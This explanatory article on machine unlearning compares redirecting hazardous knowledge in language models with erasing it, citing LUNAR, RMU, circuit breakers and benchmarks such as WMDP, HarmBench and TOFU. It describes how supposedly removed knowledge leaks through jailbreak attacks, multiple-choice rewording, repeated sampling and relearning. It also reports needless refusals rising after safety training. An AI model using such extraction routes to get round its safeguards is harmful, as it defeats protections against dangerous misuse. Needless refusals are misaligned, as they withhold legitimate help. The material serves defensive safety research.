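# Redirecting rather than erasing harmful knowledge in language models

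## What it means to redirect knowledge instead of erasing it

Redirection makes a language model safer by changing what happens inside the model when it starts to use dangerous knowledge. Language models learn from large collections of text, some of which deals with pathogens, toxic chemicals or attacks on computer systems. To redirect this knowledge, a developer retrains part of the model so that a request for it steers the model's internal state toward noise, a refusal, an admission of ignorance or a harmless substitute. The developer does not try to remove the knowledge, which may remain in the model.

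A language model has no separate entry for a piece of harmful knowledge that a developer could delete. As Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) explain in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, a database administrator can find a row and remove it, but nobody can find one training example among a model's parameters (or weights), the billions of numbers set during training. A developer can remove the unwanted documents from the training data and train a new model from scratch, but this is often prohibitively expensive for today's largest models. Redirection is one of a family of cheaper methods that start from the finished model. Researchers call nearly all of these methods "unlearning", whether or not they remove the knowledge.

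### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. The list for one token at one layer is a representation, also called an activation or a hidden state. After the last layer, a matrix turns the representation into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities for the next token.

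Each layer adds to the representation instead of replacing it. If x enters a layer, x + g(x) leaves it, where g(x) is what the layer computes. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. What an early layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. Adding a suitable vector at a single layer can also change the computation in all later layers, and many redirection methods depend on this.

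Each layer has two main parts. Attention moves information between token positions, so the representation of a question's last word can include information about names that came earlier. The MLP block (multi-layer perceptron, also called the feed-forward layer) then works on each position separately. It multiplies the representation by an up-projection matrix, which makes it longer, typically by a factor of four; applies a simple non-linear function, such as one that sets negative numbers to zero; and multiplies the result by a down-projection matrix, which returns it to its original length.

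### The MLP block as a place where facts are looked up

*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a common interpretation of the MLP block as a module for retrieving knowledge. Sukhbaatar and colleagues suggested in 2019 that such blocks resemble a key-value memory, and Geva, Schuster and colleagues examined what the memories store in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020). In their account, the up-projection holds keys, each of which responds to a certain pattern in the text. The down-projection holds a value for each key, which is a vector that pushes the output towards certain next tokens. The block's output is the sum of all the values, each weighted by how strongly its key responded.

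They tested this on a 16-layer model with 4,096 keys per layer. They sampled 160 keys, collected the 25 pieces of text that activated each key most strongly, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one for every key. One key in the top layer, for example, responded to text about television shows. The values were harder to interpret. In the upper layers, a value's top-ranked token matched the token that followed the text that most strongly activated its key up to 3.5% of the time, which is far above chance (0.0004%) but still a small minority. A typical input also activated hundreds of keys per layer at once, and in at least 68% of cases the block's combined prediction differed from that of every value in it. The block therefore does work as a lookup, but an individual fact is not stored in a single cell.

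*MLPs are Hebbians* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines storage in a way that fits this picture. A block stores a fact if, given the fact's key, its output has a larger inner product with the right value than with any wrong one. The simplest memory in the paper is a single matrix, the sum of every value multiplied by its key. In a toy version with two facts, the key (1, 0) stands for a question about the date of contract A, and (0, 1) for the same question about contract B. The output has three coordinates: one for A's date, one for B's date and one for the reply "cannot determine". Given A's key, the matrix returns (1, 0, 0), so A's date scores 1 higher than either alternative.

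Real keys overlap. If B's key is (0.6, 0.8) instead, the question about A returns (1, 0.6, 0). B's date leaks into the answer, and the margin shrinks to 0.4. Garcia and colleagues call this leak cross-talk. It is one reason changing a single fact tends to disturb neighbouring facts.

Researchers dispute how far this picture should guide an intervention. Garcia and colleagues could edit facts almost perfectly by replacing a transformer's MLP block with one that stored new facts, but this was only a proof of concept using blocks they had built for the purpose. By contrast, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of unlearning methods, report controlled experiments in which unlearning worked equally well when researchers modified randomly chosen regions of a model. A developer can probably change how a model handles a fact by editing one down-projection matrix, but this does not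 show that the fact was stored only there.

### Fine-tuning, adapters and the two sets of examples

Developers usually redirect knowledge by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on a small, chosen set of examples. They define a loss, a number that measures how far the model is from the wanted behaviour, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to reduce it.

Adjusting every weight takes a lot of computing resources, so many developers use a low-rank adapter, or LoRA. They freeze the original matrix, train two thin matrices beside it, and add their product to the original. For a matrix of 1,000 by 4,000 numbers, full fine-tuning adjusts 4 million values, while an adapter of rank 8 adjusts 8 × (1,000 + 4,000), or 40,000. Ren and colleagues conclude that an adapter cannot truly erase anything, because the base model does not change. This is clearest when the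 adapter is a separate file, since anyone can detach it and recover the old model.

The examples come in two sets. The forget set covers the knowledge that the model should stop using, and the retain set contains examples on which it should behave as before. A typical loss has a term for each set. Giving more weight to the forget term damages behaviour elsewhere, while giving too much weight to the retain term leaves the knowledge in use.

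### Finding a direction by subtracting averages

Redirecting a representation requires a destination. One common way to find one is to run the model on two groups of prompts, average each group's representations at some layer, and subtract one average from the other. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) applies this "difference-in-means" method to harmful and harmless instructions. The resulting vector points from one group's average to the other's, and its length is the distance between them.

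Suppose each representation had only two numbers. Three questions that a model can answer have the representations (2, 1), (3, 2) and (4, 0), which average (3, 1). Three nonsense questions, to which the model replies that it does not know, have the representations (0, 4), (1, 6) and (−1, 5), which average (0, 5). Subtracting the answerable average from the nonsense average gives (−3, 4), a vector of length 5.

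Scaled to length 1, this vector becomes (−0.6, 0.8), and its inner product with a representation shows which group the representation resembles. The answerable questions score −0.4, −0.2 and −2.4, and the nonsense questions score 3.2, 4.2 and 4.6. The unscaled vector can also be used to change a representation. Adding (−3, 4) to the answerable question at (2, 1) moves it to (−1, 5), among the questions to which the model replies that it does not know.

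Real cases differ mainly in size. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) describes a direction for altruism in Qwen 2.5-7B, an open model with 28 layers. A second model rated responses for altruism from 0 to 100, and the researchers kept pairs in which the altruistic response scored at least 50 and its counterpart scored below 50. They averaged the representations over each response, took the difference between the altruistic responses and their counterparts, and chose layer 20, where the effects were stable.

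The method assumes that concepts correspond to straight directions in representation space, which researchers call the linear representation hypothesis. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues, 2025) reviews the evidence and distinguishes a weak form of the hypothesis (some features are linear) from a strong form (all are). The weak form has much better support. Researchers have found usable directions for truthfulness and for facts about space and time, but a model trained on a board game represented the state of the board in a highly non-linear form. Models also seem to represent more concepts than they have dimensions, so directions overlap and changing one concept can change others. These findings leave doubt about whether the assumption holds for dangerous knowledge, because a body of technical know-how may not lie along a single direction.

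### Erasure, suppression and redirection

Erasure removes knowledge so that nobody can recover it from the weights. Suppression makes the unwanted outputs less likely without changing where the underlying representations lead. Redirection changes the model so that representations tied to the knowledge move to a different, chosen target state, though the knowledge may remain in the weights.

The toy matrix shows how the three methods differ. Before any change, the question about contract A returns (1, 0, 0). Erasure removes A's entry, so the question returns (0, 0, 0), and the date is gone from the model if no other matrix holds a copy. Suppression leaves (1, 0, 0) unchanged but lowers the score that a later stage gives to the first coordinate, so the date stays in the representation but is not the output. Redirection makes the matrix add (0, 0, 3) whenever it receives A's key. The question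 then returns (1, 0, 3), and "cannot determine" wins by 3 to 1, though the 1 for the date is still there. If the developer had overwritten the old value instead of adding to it, the result would have been (0, 0, 3), which erases the date from that matrix and also supplies a new answer. Redirection can therefore involve erasure, but it does not have to.

The same comparison exists for a full-size model. In *How Data Inter-connectivity Shapes LLMs Unlearning*, Qiu, Shen and colleagues (2024) built a set of invented contracts for testing unlearning. Each contract has 20 attributes, such as a signing date and a governing jurisdiction, which a program fills in at random. Each company name consists of six random letters and a suffix, so no model can have learned these facts before the test. In *LUNAR*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama2-7B, an open model from Meta, on such contracts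 and then applied several unlearning methods. They asked each resulting model for the effective date of the contract between Wnzatj SAS and Jzrcws SA. The true date is 06-02-1998.

| How the researchers made the model | Its reply |
|---|---|
| Training without the contract | 05-09-2002 |
| Gradient ascent: training that lowers the probability of the true answer | 06-03-2007 |
| Gradient ascent with a penalty for drifting from the original model | 06-02-1998 |
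| Preference training (DPO) | Not sure what the question is asking |
| Redirection (LUNAR) | Cannot determine the effective date of that contract |

The model trained without the contract illustrates erasure. Its weights come from a different training run, so in principle any of them may differ, and it retains nothing about this contract. Erasure leaves no sign that the fact is missing, and the model still gives a date when asked. Presumably it has learned from other contracts that such questions are answered with dates, so it makes one up.

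An invented contract is also unusually easy to erase, because the date appears nowhere else. Real knowledge appears in many documents, and a model can sometimes produce a fact it never saw. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a phone number, which a model may still generate from what it has learned about other numbers. Removing a set of documents is therefore a different goal from removing the knowledge in them. The difference could be large for knowledge of dangerous chemistry, which a model can piece together from ordinary textbooks.

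Gradient ascent alters weights throughout the model and, in the table, replaces the true date with a false one. That reply looks just like the reply of the model that never saw the contract, but the similarity is little evidence of what knowledge remains in the weights. Ren and colleagues class gradient ascent with the methods *intended* to remove knowledge, but report that no theory guarantees removal and that growing evidence points to suppression. The version with the penalty did not even suppress the date.

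LUNAR's output is the only one in the table that explicitly tells the user the model cannot supply the date. Shen and colleagues trained the down-projection matrix, usually in a single layer, and froze every other weight, including any that helped to store the date. Experiments are needed to show whether someone can recover such knowledge. The replies in the table are all to one question, which Shen and colleagues chose as an illustration, so they show what kinds of behaviour occur but not how often.

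### Cases that test the definitions

Published classifications group these methods differently. Ren and colleagues sort methods by intention into removal and suppression, and put redirection under suppression because it accepts that the model may still encode the knowledge. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels: behavioural suppression, weakening of the knowledge in the model's representations, and true forgetting, which means behaving like a model trained without the forget set. None of the methods it reviews achieves true forgetting. Both schemes focus on how much knowledge remains. Separating redirection from suppression also takes into account where the model's internal state goes, which an investigator can measure even when the amount of remaining knowledge is uncertain.

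Researchers apply the word "unlearning" to every case below, so the word alone does not distinguish them. *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning* (2026), for instance, counts both lowering the probability of a text and training a model to refuse among the mainstream forms of unlearning. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that the word should be reserved for producing a model that is exactly or approximately indistinguishable from one trained without a precisely specified set of data. They concede that it could still serve as an umbrella term if authors added qualifiers and tied them to explicit guarantees.

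Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) trains a model to move its representations of the forget set towards a random vector, so that later layers receive nothing useful. Yoon and colleagues call this obfuscation. It is redirection because the loss sets a target for the internal state, even though that target is random.

Refusal training is harder to classify. A developer fine-tunes the model on forbidden questions paired with polite refusals, which changes the weights, but the loss scores only the output text. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), whose own method reroutes harmful representations, object that refusal training creates refusal states inside the model but leaves the harmful states accessible to anyone who gets past the refusal. On that description, refusal training is suppression. The distinction is not sharp,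 since any fine-tuning shifts representations somewhat, and refusal training could in principle move the harmful ones permanently. A refusal-trained model and a LUNAR model may give a user the same response, so telling them apart would require examining their layers.

An external filter checks the user's request or the model's answer and blocks what it classifies as harmful. This suppresses the system's outputs without changing the model or redirecting its knowledge, so anyone who obtains the weights has the original model. Bogen and colleagues doubt that filters have anything to do with unlearning. They point out that a filter must be able to identify Spiderman to block pictures of him, so the system as a whole still contains the information.

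*Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues, 2025) is the hardest case for the definitions because it combines redirection with deletion. It deals with image classifiers that have learned from corrupted data, such as pictures with a hidden mark that makes the network assign the wrong label. A developer usually finds only some of the corrupted pictures, and the rest stay in the training data and spoil any attempt at repair. REM first adds new, randomly initialised neurons to the network. It then trains the original part to stop producing the wrong labels on the known corrupted pictures, which also damages its general accuracy. To repair that damage, REM trains the network on all the data, including the corrupted pictures. Each picture passes through the whole original part and its own random selection of the new neurons, except that the known corrupted pictures all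 share one selection, which becomes a channel for the corruption. Finally, REM discards the new neurons.

In a test with the hidden mark, the researchers knew half of the corrupted pictures. The original part at first gave the corrupted label 99% of the time, but after five rounds of training it did so about 10% of the time, which is chance for ten classes. Across three kinds of corruption and ten rates of discovery, a small network repaired with REM gave the correct label to 81% of the corrupted pictures. Retraining from scratch without the known corrupted pictures reached only 54%, because the network learned the same errors again from the undiscovered ones.

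REM redirects corruption in order to delete it, so it comes nearer to erasure than a method that leaves the rerouted material in place. But it removes only the corruption that actually moved into the neurons it discards. The accuracy figures suggest that much of it did, but accuracy measures outputs, and a network can stop giving a wrong label while traces of the corruption remain in its weights. The rerouting step also contributes less to the result than the paper implies by calling it "essential". When Schoepf and colleagues left out only this step, the combined score for repair and general accuracy fell from 73.4 to 69.8, whereas the removal step alone scored 56.4.

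## What a redirection must guarantee and how each guarantee is tested

Suppose a developer wants a model to reply "I can't help with that" whenever someone asks how to make a certain toxin, and otherwise to behave as before. The model can fail in five ways, so it has to meet five requirements. In the table, H is the set of requests that call for the harmful knowledge, in any wording or format, and B is the set of harmless requests. T is the target, treated as a region of representation space because training rarely moves a representation to an exact point. The developer chooses the limits ε, δ and q.

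| Requirement | Formal statement | Usual test | A model that fails only this requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | For every request in H, the representation at the chosen layer lies in T | Questions about the knowledge, in several formats and under attack | Refuses the plain question but picks the right answer in a multiple-choice version |
| Selectivity | For every request in B, the output probabilities differ from the original model's by at most ε | General exams, the retain set, counts of needless refusals | Also refuses to explain how hospitals treat the poisoning |
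| Harmless target | Whenever the representation lies in T, the probability of a harmful answer is at most δ | A classifier or a person reads the answers | Gives correct instructions for a different toxin |
| Coherent output | Whenever the representation lies in T, the answer scores at least q for readability and relevance | Fluency ratings, similarity to a good refusal | Produces a string of unrelated words |
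| Persistence | After any change in a stated set C, the model still meets the other four requirements | Fine-tuning or compressing the model, then repeating the tests | Refuses correctly until someone fine-tunes it on cookery recipes |

A guarantee of persistence must state which changes it covers, because nobody can guarantee persistence against every change. Anyone with enough new documents and computing power could teach the knowledge to any model from scratch, so relearning tests limit how much further training the tester may use.

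Most tests examine only the text a model generates, which is indirect evidence about its representations. They also use only a few hundred or a few thousand requests, while H and B have no size limit.

### Hazardous knowledge: WMDP and MMLU

WMDP (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) is a widely used test of dangerous knowledge. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) described 4,157 questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. *TULIP* (Kim, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used a version with 3,668. Each question has four options, so guessing gives a score of about 25%. The model's answer is whichever of the letters A to D it gives the highest score.

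Publishing questions about dangerous knowledge would help attackers, so Li and colleagues wrote questions about its precursors, neighbours and components. To check this substitute, they held back 122 biosecurity questions that they considered too sensitive to release. Two models were about as accurate on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning.

Li and colleagues then applied CUT, a method that pushes a model's representations of hazardous text away from those of an expert and towards those of a novice. In Zephyr-7B, an open model, accuracy fell from 65.5% to 29.3% on biosecurity and from 42.9% to 24.9% on cybersecurity. They argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge an attacker would need. But a score near chance (25%) can also mean that the model has lost the ability to choose an option. In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025)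 tested a model treated with NPO (negative preference optimisation), a method related to gradient ascent but more stable. The model's accuracy stayed at 26% under every setting. When they added a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", the model chose it more than 90% of the time, and its free-text answers were gibberish.

Researchers disagree about whether gibberish is a failure. When an automated attack on a CUT model still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps, Li and colleagues counted this as a sign of resilience. Shen and colleagues consider gibberish an unwanted side effect and want the model to respond that it cannot answer. Gibberish gives an attacker nothing useful, but it also leaves an ordinary user without an explanation when a harmless question triggers the redirection by mistake.

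Testers usually pair WMDP with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, to measure selectivity. CUT lowered Zephyr-7B's overall MMLU score only from 58.5% to 57.0%. Scores held up in college biology and computer science but fell sharply in virology and computer security, the subjects closest to the forget set. The overall score hides such losses because, if every subject counts equally, a 30-point fall in one subject lowers the average by only about half a point.

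### Harmful requests under attack: HarmBench

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) measures whether a model complies with harmful requests, not what the model knows. It contains 510 behaviours that most people would not want a public model to show, such as helping with cybercrime or harassment. Of these, 400 use text alone and 110 include an image. Developers may tune their methods on 100 of the behaviours but must keep the other 410 for the final test.

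For each behaviour, an attack method generates a set of prompts and the model completes each one. The attack success rate is the fraction of completions that a classifier labels as showing the behaviour. With older scoring methods, changing the length of the completions moved this rate by up to 30%, so Mazeika and colleagues fixed the length at 512 tokens. They also checked that their classifier could handle difficult cases, such as a model that first refuses and then complies.

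Zou and colleagues ran HarmBench on Llama-3-8B, another open model, before and after rerouting its harmful representations. Across nine attacks and one setting without an attack, the average share of harmful requests the model fulfilled fell from 38.1% to 3.8%. Its score on knowledge and reasoning tests fell only from 68.8 to 68.3, but its rate of needless refusals on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, rose from 2.2% to 6.2%. Knowledge and reasoning tests are unlikely to detect this loss of selectivity, because few of their questions resemble harmful requests.

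HarmBench is also a poor test of coherence. It counts both gibberish and clear refusals as failed attacks, so a method that turns representations into noise can score as well as one that produces a helpful explanation.

### Invented authors and contracts: TOFU and PISTOL

Nobody knows exactly which documents taught a model about toxins, so testers have no otherwise identical model without that knowledge to compare it with. *TOFU* (2024) solves this problem with invented facts. GPT-4 made up 200 authors from attributes such as birthplace and gender, with 20 question-answer pairs about each. A tester fine-tunes one model on all 4,000 pairs and another on everything except the forget set, which contains the pairs about the authors to be forgotten. The tester then applies an unlearning method to the first model and compares it with the second.

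The forget set covers 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors, which gives 40, 200 or 400 pairs. *Distribution Preference Optimization* (2025) also describes 100 questions about real authors and 117 about world facts. These questions test whether damage spreads from the forgotten authors to related knowledge and then to general knowledge.

TOFU's main score, forget quality, is the p-value of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For each question, the tester divides the probability that a model gives to wrong answers by the probability it gives to right ones. The test compares the distribution of these ratios in the unlearned model with the distribution in the retrained model. A low p-value means the two distributions differ by more than chance would explain, and *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) treats a value above 0.05 as evidence of meaningful forgetting.

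This standard is lenient because a high p-value can also mean that the sample was too small to detect a difference. Kim and colleagues report an average forget quality for LUNAR on Llama-3.1-8B of 0.62 with 1% of the authors, 0.54 with 5% and 0.16 with 10%. A larger forget set makes the task harder, but it also makes the test more sensitive, since a test with 400 questions can detect smaller differences than one with 40.

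PISTOL, built by Qiu and colleagues, is the set of invented contracts that includes the one between Wnzatj SAS and Jzrcws SA. Kim and colleagues use a version with 20 contracts among 24 parties and 400 questions. The model must forget the sales contract between companies A and C but keep every other contract, including any others that A or C signed. This tests selectivity more strictly than unrelated questions do. Most answers are as short as a date, so they are easier to score than TOFU's full sentences.

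### The deviation score and what ROUGE misses

Shen and colleagues combine coverage and selectivity in a single number. They start with ROUGE-1 recall, the share of the words in the reference answer that also appear in the model's answer. The ideal is 0 on the forget set and 1 on the retain set, and the deviation score is the distance from that ideal, multiplied by 100:

deviation score = 100 × √(forget-ROUGE² + (1 − retain-ROUGE)²)

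A model with a forget-ROUGE of 0.05 and a retain-ROUGE of 0.95 scores 100 × √(0.0025 + 0.0025), or about 7.1. A model that answers everything perfectly, including what it should have forgotten, scores 100, and so does a model that answers nothing. The formula gives leaks and lost knowledge equal weight, so a model with a forget-ROUGE of 0.07 and a retain-ROUGE of 1.00 scores 7.0, the same as a model with 0.00 and 0.93. For a dangerous fact, most developers would presumably prefer the second model.

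On PISTOL with Llama2-7B, LUNAR scored 7.8, preference training (DPO) scored 22.8, and the model trained without the contract did worst, at 34.1. That model's forget-ROUGE could therefore have been as high as 0.34, though it had never seen the answers. It probably guessed some correctly, since a question about jurisdiction, for example, has few plausible answers.

ROUGE counts shared words and does not measure whether an answer is true. For the contract dated 06-02-1998, the invented date 05-09-2002 scores 0, the same as an empty answer. When answers are full sentences, a wrong one can score high. One 13-word reference answer in TOFU names an author, Moshe Ben-David, and repeats the place and date of birth given in the question. In an example from Reisizadeh and colleagues, a retrained model repeats the same details but names the author as Amos Golan. This wrong answer contains 10 of the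 13 reference words and scores 0.77. A polite refusal that repeats the question also gains points this way, which is how Shen and colleagues explain LUNAR's worse score of 14.9 on TOFU.

A very low ROUGE can also be a warning sign. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) tests several methods on TOFU and finds that those with a much lower ROUGE than a retrained model produced mostly nonsense. Reisizadeh and colleagues avoid some of these problems by using an entailment score, in which a second model judges whether a reader would infer the correct fact from the answer.

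Shen and colleagues measure coherence by using sentence embeddings to calculate how close an answer is in meaning to a set of good refusals. On PISTOL with Llama2-7B, LUNAR scored 0.677 and the retrained model 0.355. But they also used a similar calculation to choose which layer LUNAR would change, so the comparison favours their method. Mazeika and colleagues warn that researchers testing attacks sometimes evaluate a method with the same measure they optimised.

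### The same fact in four formats

A model may refuse to say when Stephen King was born and still choose 1947 from a list. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (Ye, Zhang and Wu, 2025) introduces ORT, a benchmark about 200 well-known people, to measure this kind of failure. ORT has plain questions, fill-in-the-blank sentences, multiple-choice questions, and questions the model must answer one character at a time. Ye and colleagues compared the probability of the right answer before and after unlearning. The table gives their results for Llama-3-8B after refusal tuning, another name for refusal training.

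| Format | Before | After | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 46.1% | 19.3% | −58% |
| Fill in the blank | 77.5% | 51.1% | −34% |
| One character at a time | 42.5% | 34.3% | −19% |
| Multiple choice | 71.5% | 67.4% | −6% |

The effect was strongest in the format most like the training examples. If the multiple-choice questions had four options, a model with no knowledge would still give the right letter a probability of about 25%, so complete forgetting would appear as a fall of about 65%. Refusal tuning produced a much smaller fall.

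Gradient ascent, which Ye and colleagues applied to ordinary text instead of questions, cut the probability by 49% when the model had to fill in a blank but by only 20% in multiple choice. Their explanation is that the training makes the token "1947" less likely and has no effect on the token "A", even when option A is 1947. ROCR, their own redirection method, did better than the other two but still cut the multiple-choice probability by only 24.5%.

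Refusal tuning also damaged selectivity. The probability of the right answer to plain questions in the *retain* set fell by 48%, and the model sometimes refused questions unrelated to the forgotten people. Its score on TriviaQA, where the model writes its own answers, dropped significantly, but its MMLU score hardly changed, so a tester using only multiple-choice exams would have missed most of the damage. Asking only plain questions would also have led the tester to overestimate the coverage.

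A large drop on the forget set can be misleading if nobody tests the retain set in the same format. In Mistral-7B, NPO cut the probability of answers given character by character by 80% on the forget set and 72% on the retain set, so most of the apparent forgetting was general damage.

### Why one answer per question can hide a leak

Many evaluations use greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs the most probable next token and so gives the same answer every time. Deployed models usually draw each token at random according to its probability. Greedy decoding can miss a forbidden answer that has a probability of 1%, but a user who asks often enough will probably see it. HarmBench, by Mazeika and colleagues, has this limitation because it uses one greedy completion for each prompt.

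Reisizadeh and colleagues measure the risk with leak@k, the expected score of the most revealing answer among k samples. If each answer either leaks or does not, and c of n sampled answers leak, their estimate is

leak@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. Suppose 2 of 200 answers leak. A single random sample reveals the fact 1% of the time, but a batch of 64 contains at least one leak 54% of the time. Reisizadeh and colleagues also found that the first sensitive token matters most. Once the model happens to produce it, the rest of the answer becomes very likely.

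They tested a small Llama model on TOFU, drew 200 answers per question and scored them for entailment. For the model treated with NPO, leakage rose from 0.206 with one sample to 0.745 with 128. Leakage also rose for the retrained model, which was never trained on the facts, from 0.169 to 0.622. Much of the increase must therefore come from lucky guesses, and the gap of 0.12 between the two models at 128 samples is better evidence of remaining knowledge than the 0.745 alone.

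The same problem affects redirection. An RMU model leaked almost nothing on WMDP when sampling settings kept its answers close to the most probable ones, but it clearly leaked more over repeated samples when the settings allowed the full range of tokens. A developer who publishes a model's weights cannot control these settings.

### Testing the representations themselves

Some tests examine the model's internal representations instead of its answers. Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict the correct option on WMDP questions from the representations of a model treated with CUT. The classifier did only slightly better than chance at every layer, which suggests that CUT had done more than block the model's output. A more complex classifier might still have done better.

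Kim and colleagues copied the representation at one layer, for one token, from a Llama model that had learned all of TOFU into a model trained without the forget set. The second model predicted 61% of the tokens in the forget-set answers on its own and 100% with the copied representation. So at some intermediate layer the representation already holds the answer, and later layers only convert it into text. The depth of that layer varied widely between questions. Kim and colleagues conclude that redirecting every question at the same layer, as RMU and LUNAR do in their standard forms, cannot give full coverage.

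### Measurements and guarantees

The formal requirements apply to *every* request in H or B, so a single leak disproves full coverage. Zou and colleagues measured an average attack success rate of 3.8%, which shows that coverage in their experiment was incomplete. Even a rate of 0% would have shown only that those attacks had failed, because no finite number of clean answers can prove full coverage.

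Statistics can turn a measurement into a guarantee of limited scope. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn, 2024) derives an upper limit on the chance that a model's next answer will leak. If a tester samples one prompt n times and sees no leaks, the limit at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For 200 answers without a leak, this is about 1.5%, and a model with a leak rate just under that limit would still leak at least once in more than half of all batches of 64 answers. The guarantee covers only the tested prompt and sampling settings. Testing randomly chosen prompts could extend it to an average over similar prompts, but not to prompts an attacker chooses deliberately.

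A proof about training is a different kind of guarantee. Shen and colleagues show that LUNAR's training problem has an exact solution, because the down-projection is a single matrix and the problem amounts to linear regression. They stack the matrix's inputs for all training tokens into H (here a matrix, not the set of harmful requests) and the wanted outputs into A. The best weights are then

W = (HᵀH + λI)⁻¹HᵀA

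where I is the identity matrix and λ is a small positive number that keeps the solution stable. Shen and colleagues take this as a guarantee that training converges.

Convergence means that training settles on the best compromise, which may still be a bad one. Suppose a forget example and a retain example both have the input 1, but the outputs should be 3 and 0. Ignoring λ, the best single weight is 1.5, which is wrong for both. The solution also depends only on the training examples, so convergence does not rule out a leak in response to a new question.

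Zou and colleagues argue more broadly that a harmful answer depends on certain representations whatever prompt produced it, so a developer who reroutes those representations does not need to anticipate every attack. This is a good reason to expect wider coverage than refusal training gives, but it assumes that the training examples capture all the relevant representations. When they trained on one category of harm at a time, protection against other categories depended largely on how similar those categories were to the training category. They also limit their claims to single-turn conversations.

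### Why a retrained model is a poor ideal for redirection

Unlearning research often takes a model retrained without the forget set as its ideal. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) defines this goal as an average squared distance of at most ε between the unlearned and retrained models' predictions on a test set. It proves that when two linear models learn the same data in different orders and so end up with slightly different weights, gradient ascent on the forget set makes the difference between them grow exponentially. A difference of 0.01 that grows by 10% per step, for example, exceeds 1 after 50 steps. The same procedure therefore cannot bring both models close to the same retrained model.

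Yu and colleagues saw similar divergence in Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. But their theorem applies only to methods that use the forget set alone. LUNAR, RMU and the method from Zou and colleagues also train on a retain set, so the theorem does not show that they must miss the ideal.

A more basic problem is that redirection aims for different behavior from the retrained model's. The model retrained without the PISTOL contract invents a date, while LUNAR is supposed to say that it cannot determine one. The better LUNAR does this, the less it resembles the retrained model. In Kim and colleagues' tests on PISTOL with Llama2-7B, LUNAR's forget quality was only 0.08, against 0.80 for their method, TULIP. By the deviation score, LUNAR did far better than the retrained model. These results conflict because forget quality improves when answers resemble those of a model that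 guesses, while the deviation score improves when answers omit the reference words.

Retraining is also not a reliable standard of safety. Shen and colleagues point out that a retrained model can use the missing facts if someone puts them in the prompt. And for the knowledge that WMDP covers, testers usually have no retrained model to compare with.

Retrained models are still useful as a control, because they show how often a model without the knowledge guesses correctly. But a safe model may need to answer correctly even less often. Reisizadeh and colleagues developed a method that repeatedly samples the model's answers and adds the leaking ones to the forget set. After 128 samples, the resulting model's leakage on TOFU was 0.041, compared with 0.622 for the retrained model. It would fail a test that requires matching the retrained model, but for dangerous knowledge the lower leakage would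 be an improvement, since a correct guess can do as much harm as a remembered fact.

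## Sending harmful representations to a random target

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) was developed from CUT, which pushed the representations of harmful text towards those of a novice. Li and colleagues later found that CUT worked because it made the representations longer, and that the direction did not matter. They replaced the novice vector with a random one of the same length, and the simpler method performed just as well.

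### The training procedure

The developer first chooses a layer, usually an early one. Li and colleagues used layer 7 for the open models Zephyr-7B and Mixtral-8x7B, and layer 15 for Yi-34B, also open. The developer then draws a vector u of random numbers between 0 and 1, scales it to length 1, and multiplies it by a chosen number c. The result, c·u, is the target for every token of every forget-set text throughout training.

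The loss has one term for each set of examples:

loss = mean over forget-set tokens of ‖h − c·u‖² + α × mean over retain-set tokens of ‖h − h₀‖²

Here h is a token's representation at the chosen layer, h₀ is the same token's representation in a frozen copy of the original model, and ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. The first term pulls forget-set representations to the target, the second holds retain-set representations at their old values, and α sets the balance between them. Li and colleagues used c = 6.5 and α = 1,200 for Zephyr-7B, and c = 300 and α = 350 for Yi-34B.

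One update shows how the two terms interact. Suppose a matrix maps two-number keys to three-number representations. A forget-set token has the key (1, 0) and the representation (1, −1, 0). A retain-set token has the key (0.6, 0.8), which overlaps with the forget-set key. With u = (2/3, 1/3, 2/3) and c = 6, the target is cu = (4, 2, 4).

1. The gap between the forget-set representation and the target is (3, 3, 4), so the forget term is 9 + 9 + 16 = 34. The retain term is 0, because the model has not changed yet.
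2. An update with a step size of 0.1 moves the representation by 2 × 0.1 × (3, 3, 4), or (0.6, 0.6, 0.8). It is now (1.6, −0.4, 0.8), and the forget term has fallen to 21.8.
3. Because the keys overlap, the same change to the matrix shifts the retain-set representation by 0.6 times as much, or (0.36, 0.36, 0.48). The retain term rises to 0.49.
4. From the next update on, the retain term pulls that representation back, with a strength that depends on α.

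In this example, a matrix can satisfy both terms exactly because the two keys point in different directions. The more similar the keys are, the more the matrix has to change.

In a full-size model, Li and colleagues trained only the MLP blocks of the chosen layer and the two layers before it, for at most 500 batches. Their forget set contained biology papers and documents from GitHub, but not the WMDP questions. Their retain set was Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They used it instead of the harmless biology and computing texts they had also collected, because RMU worked better when the retain set was clearly different from the forget set.

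### Why a random target suppresses knowledge

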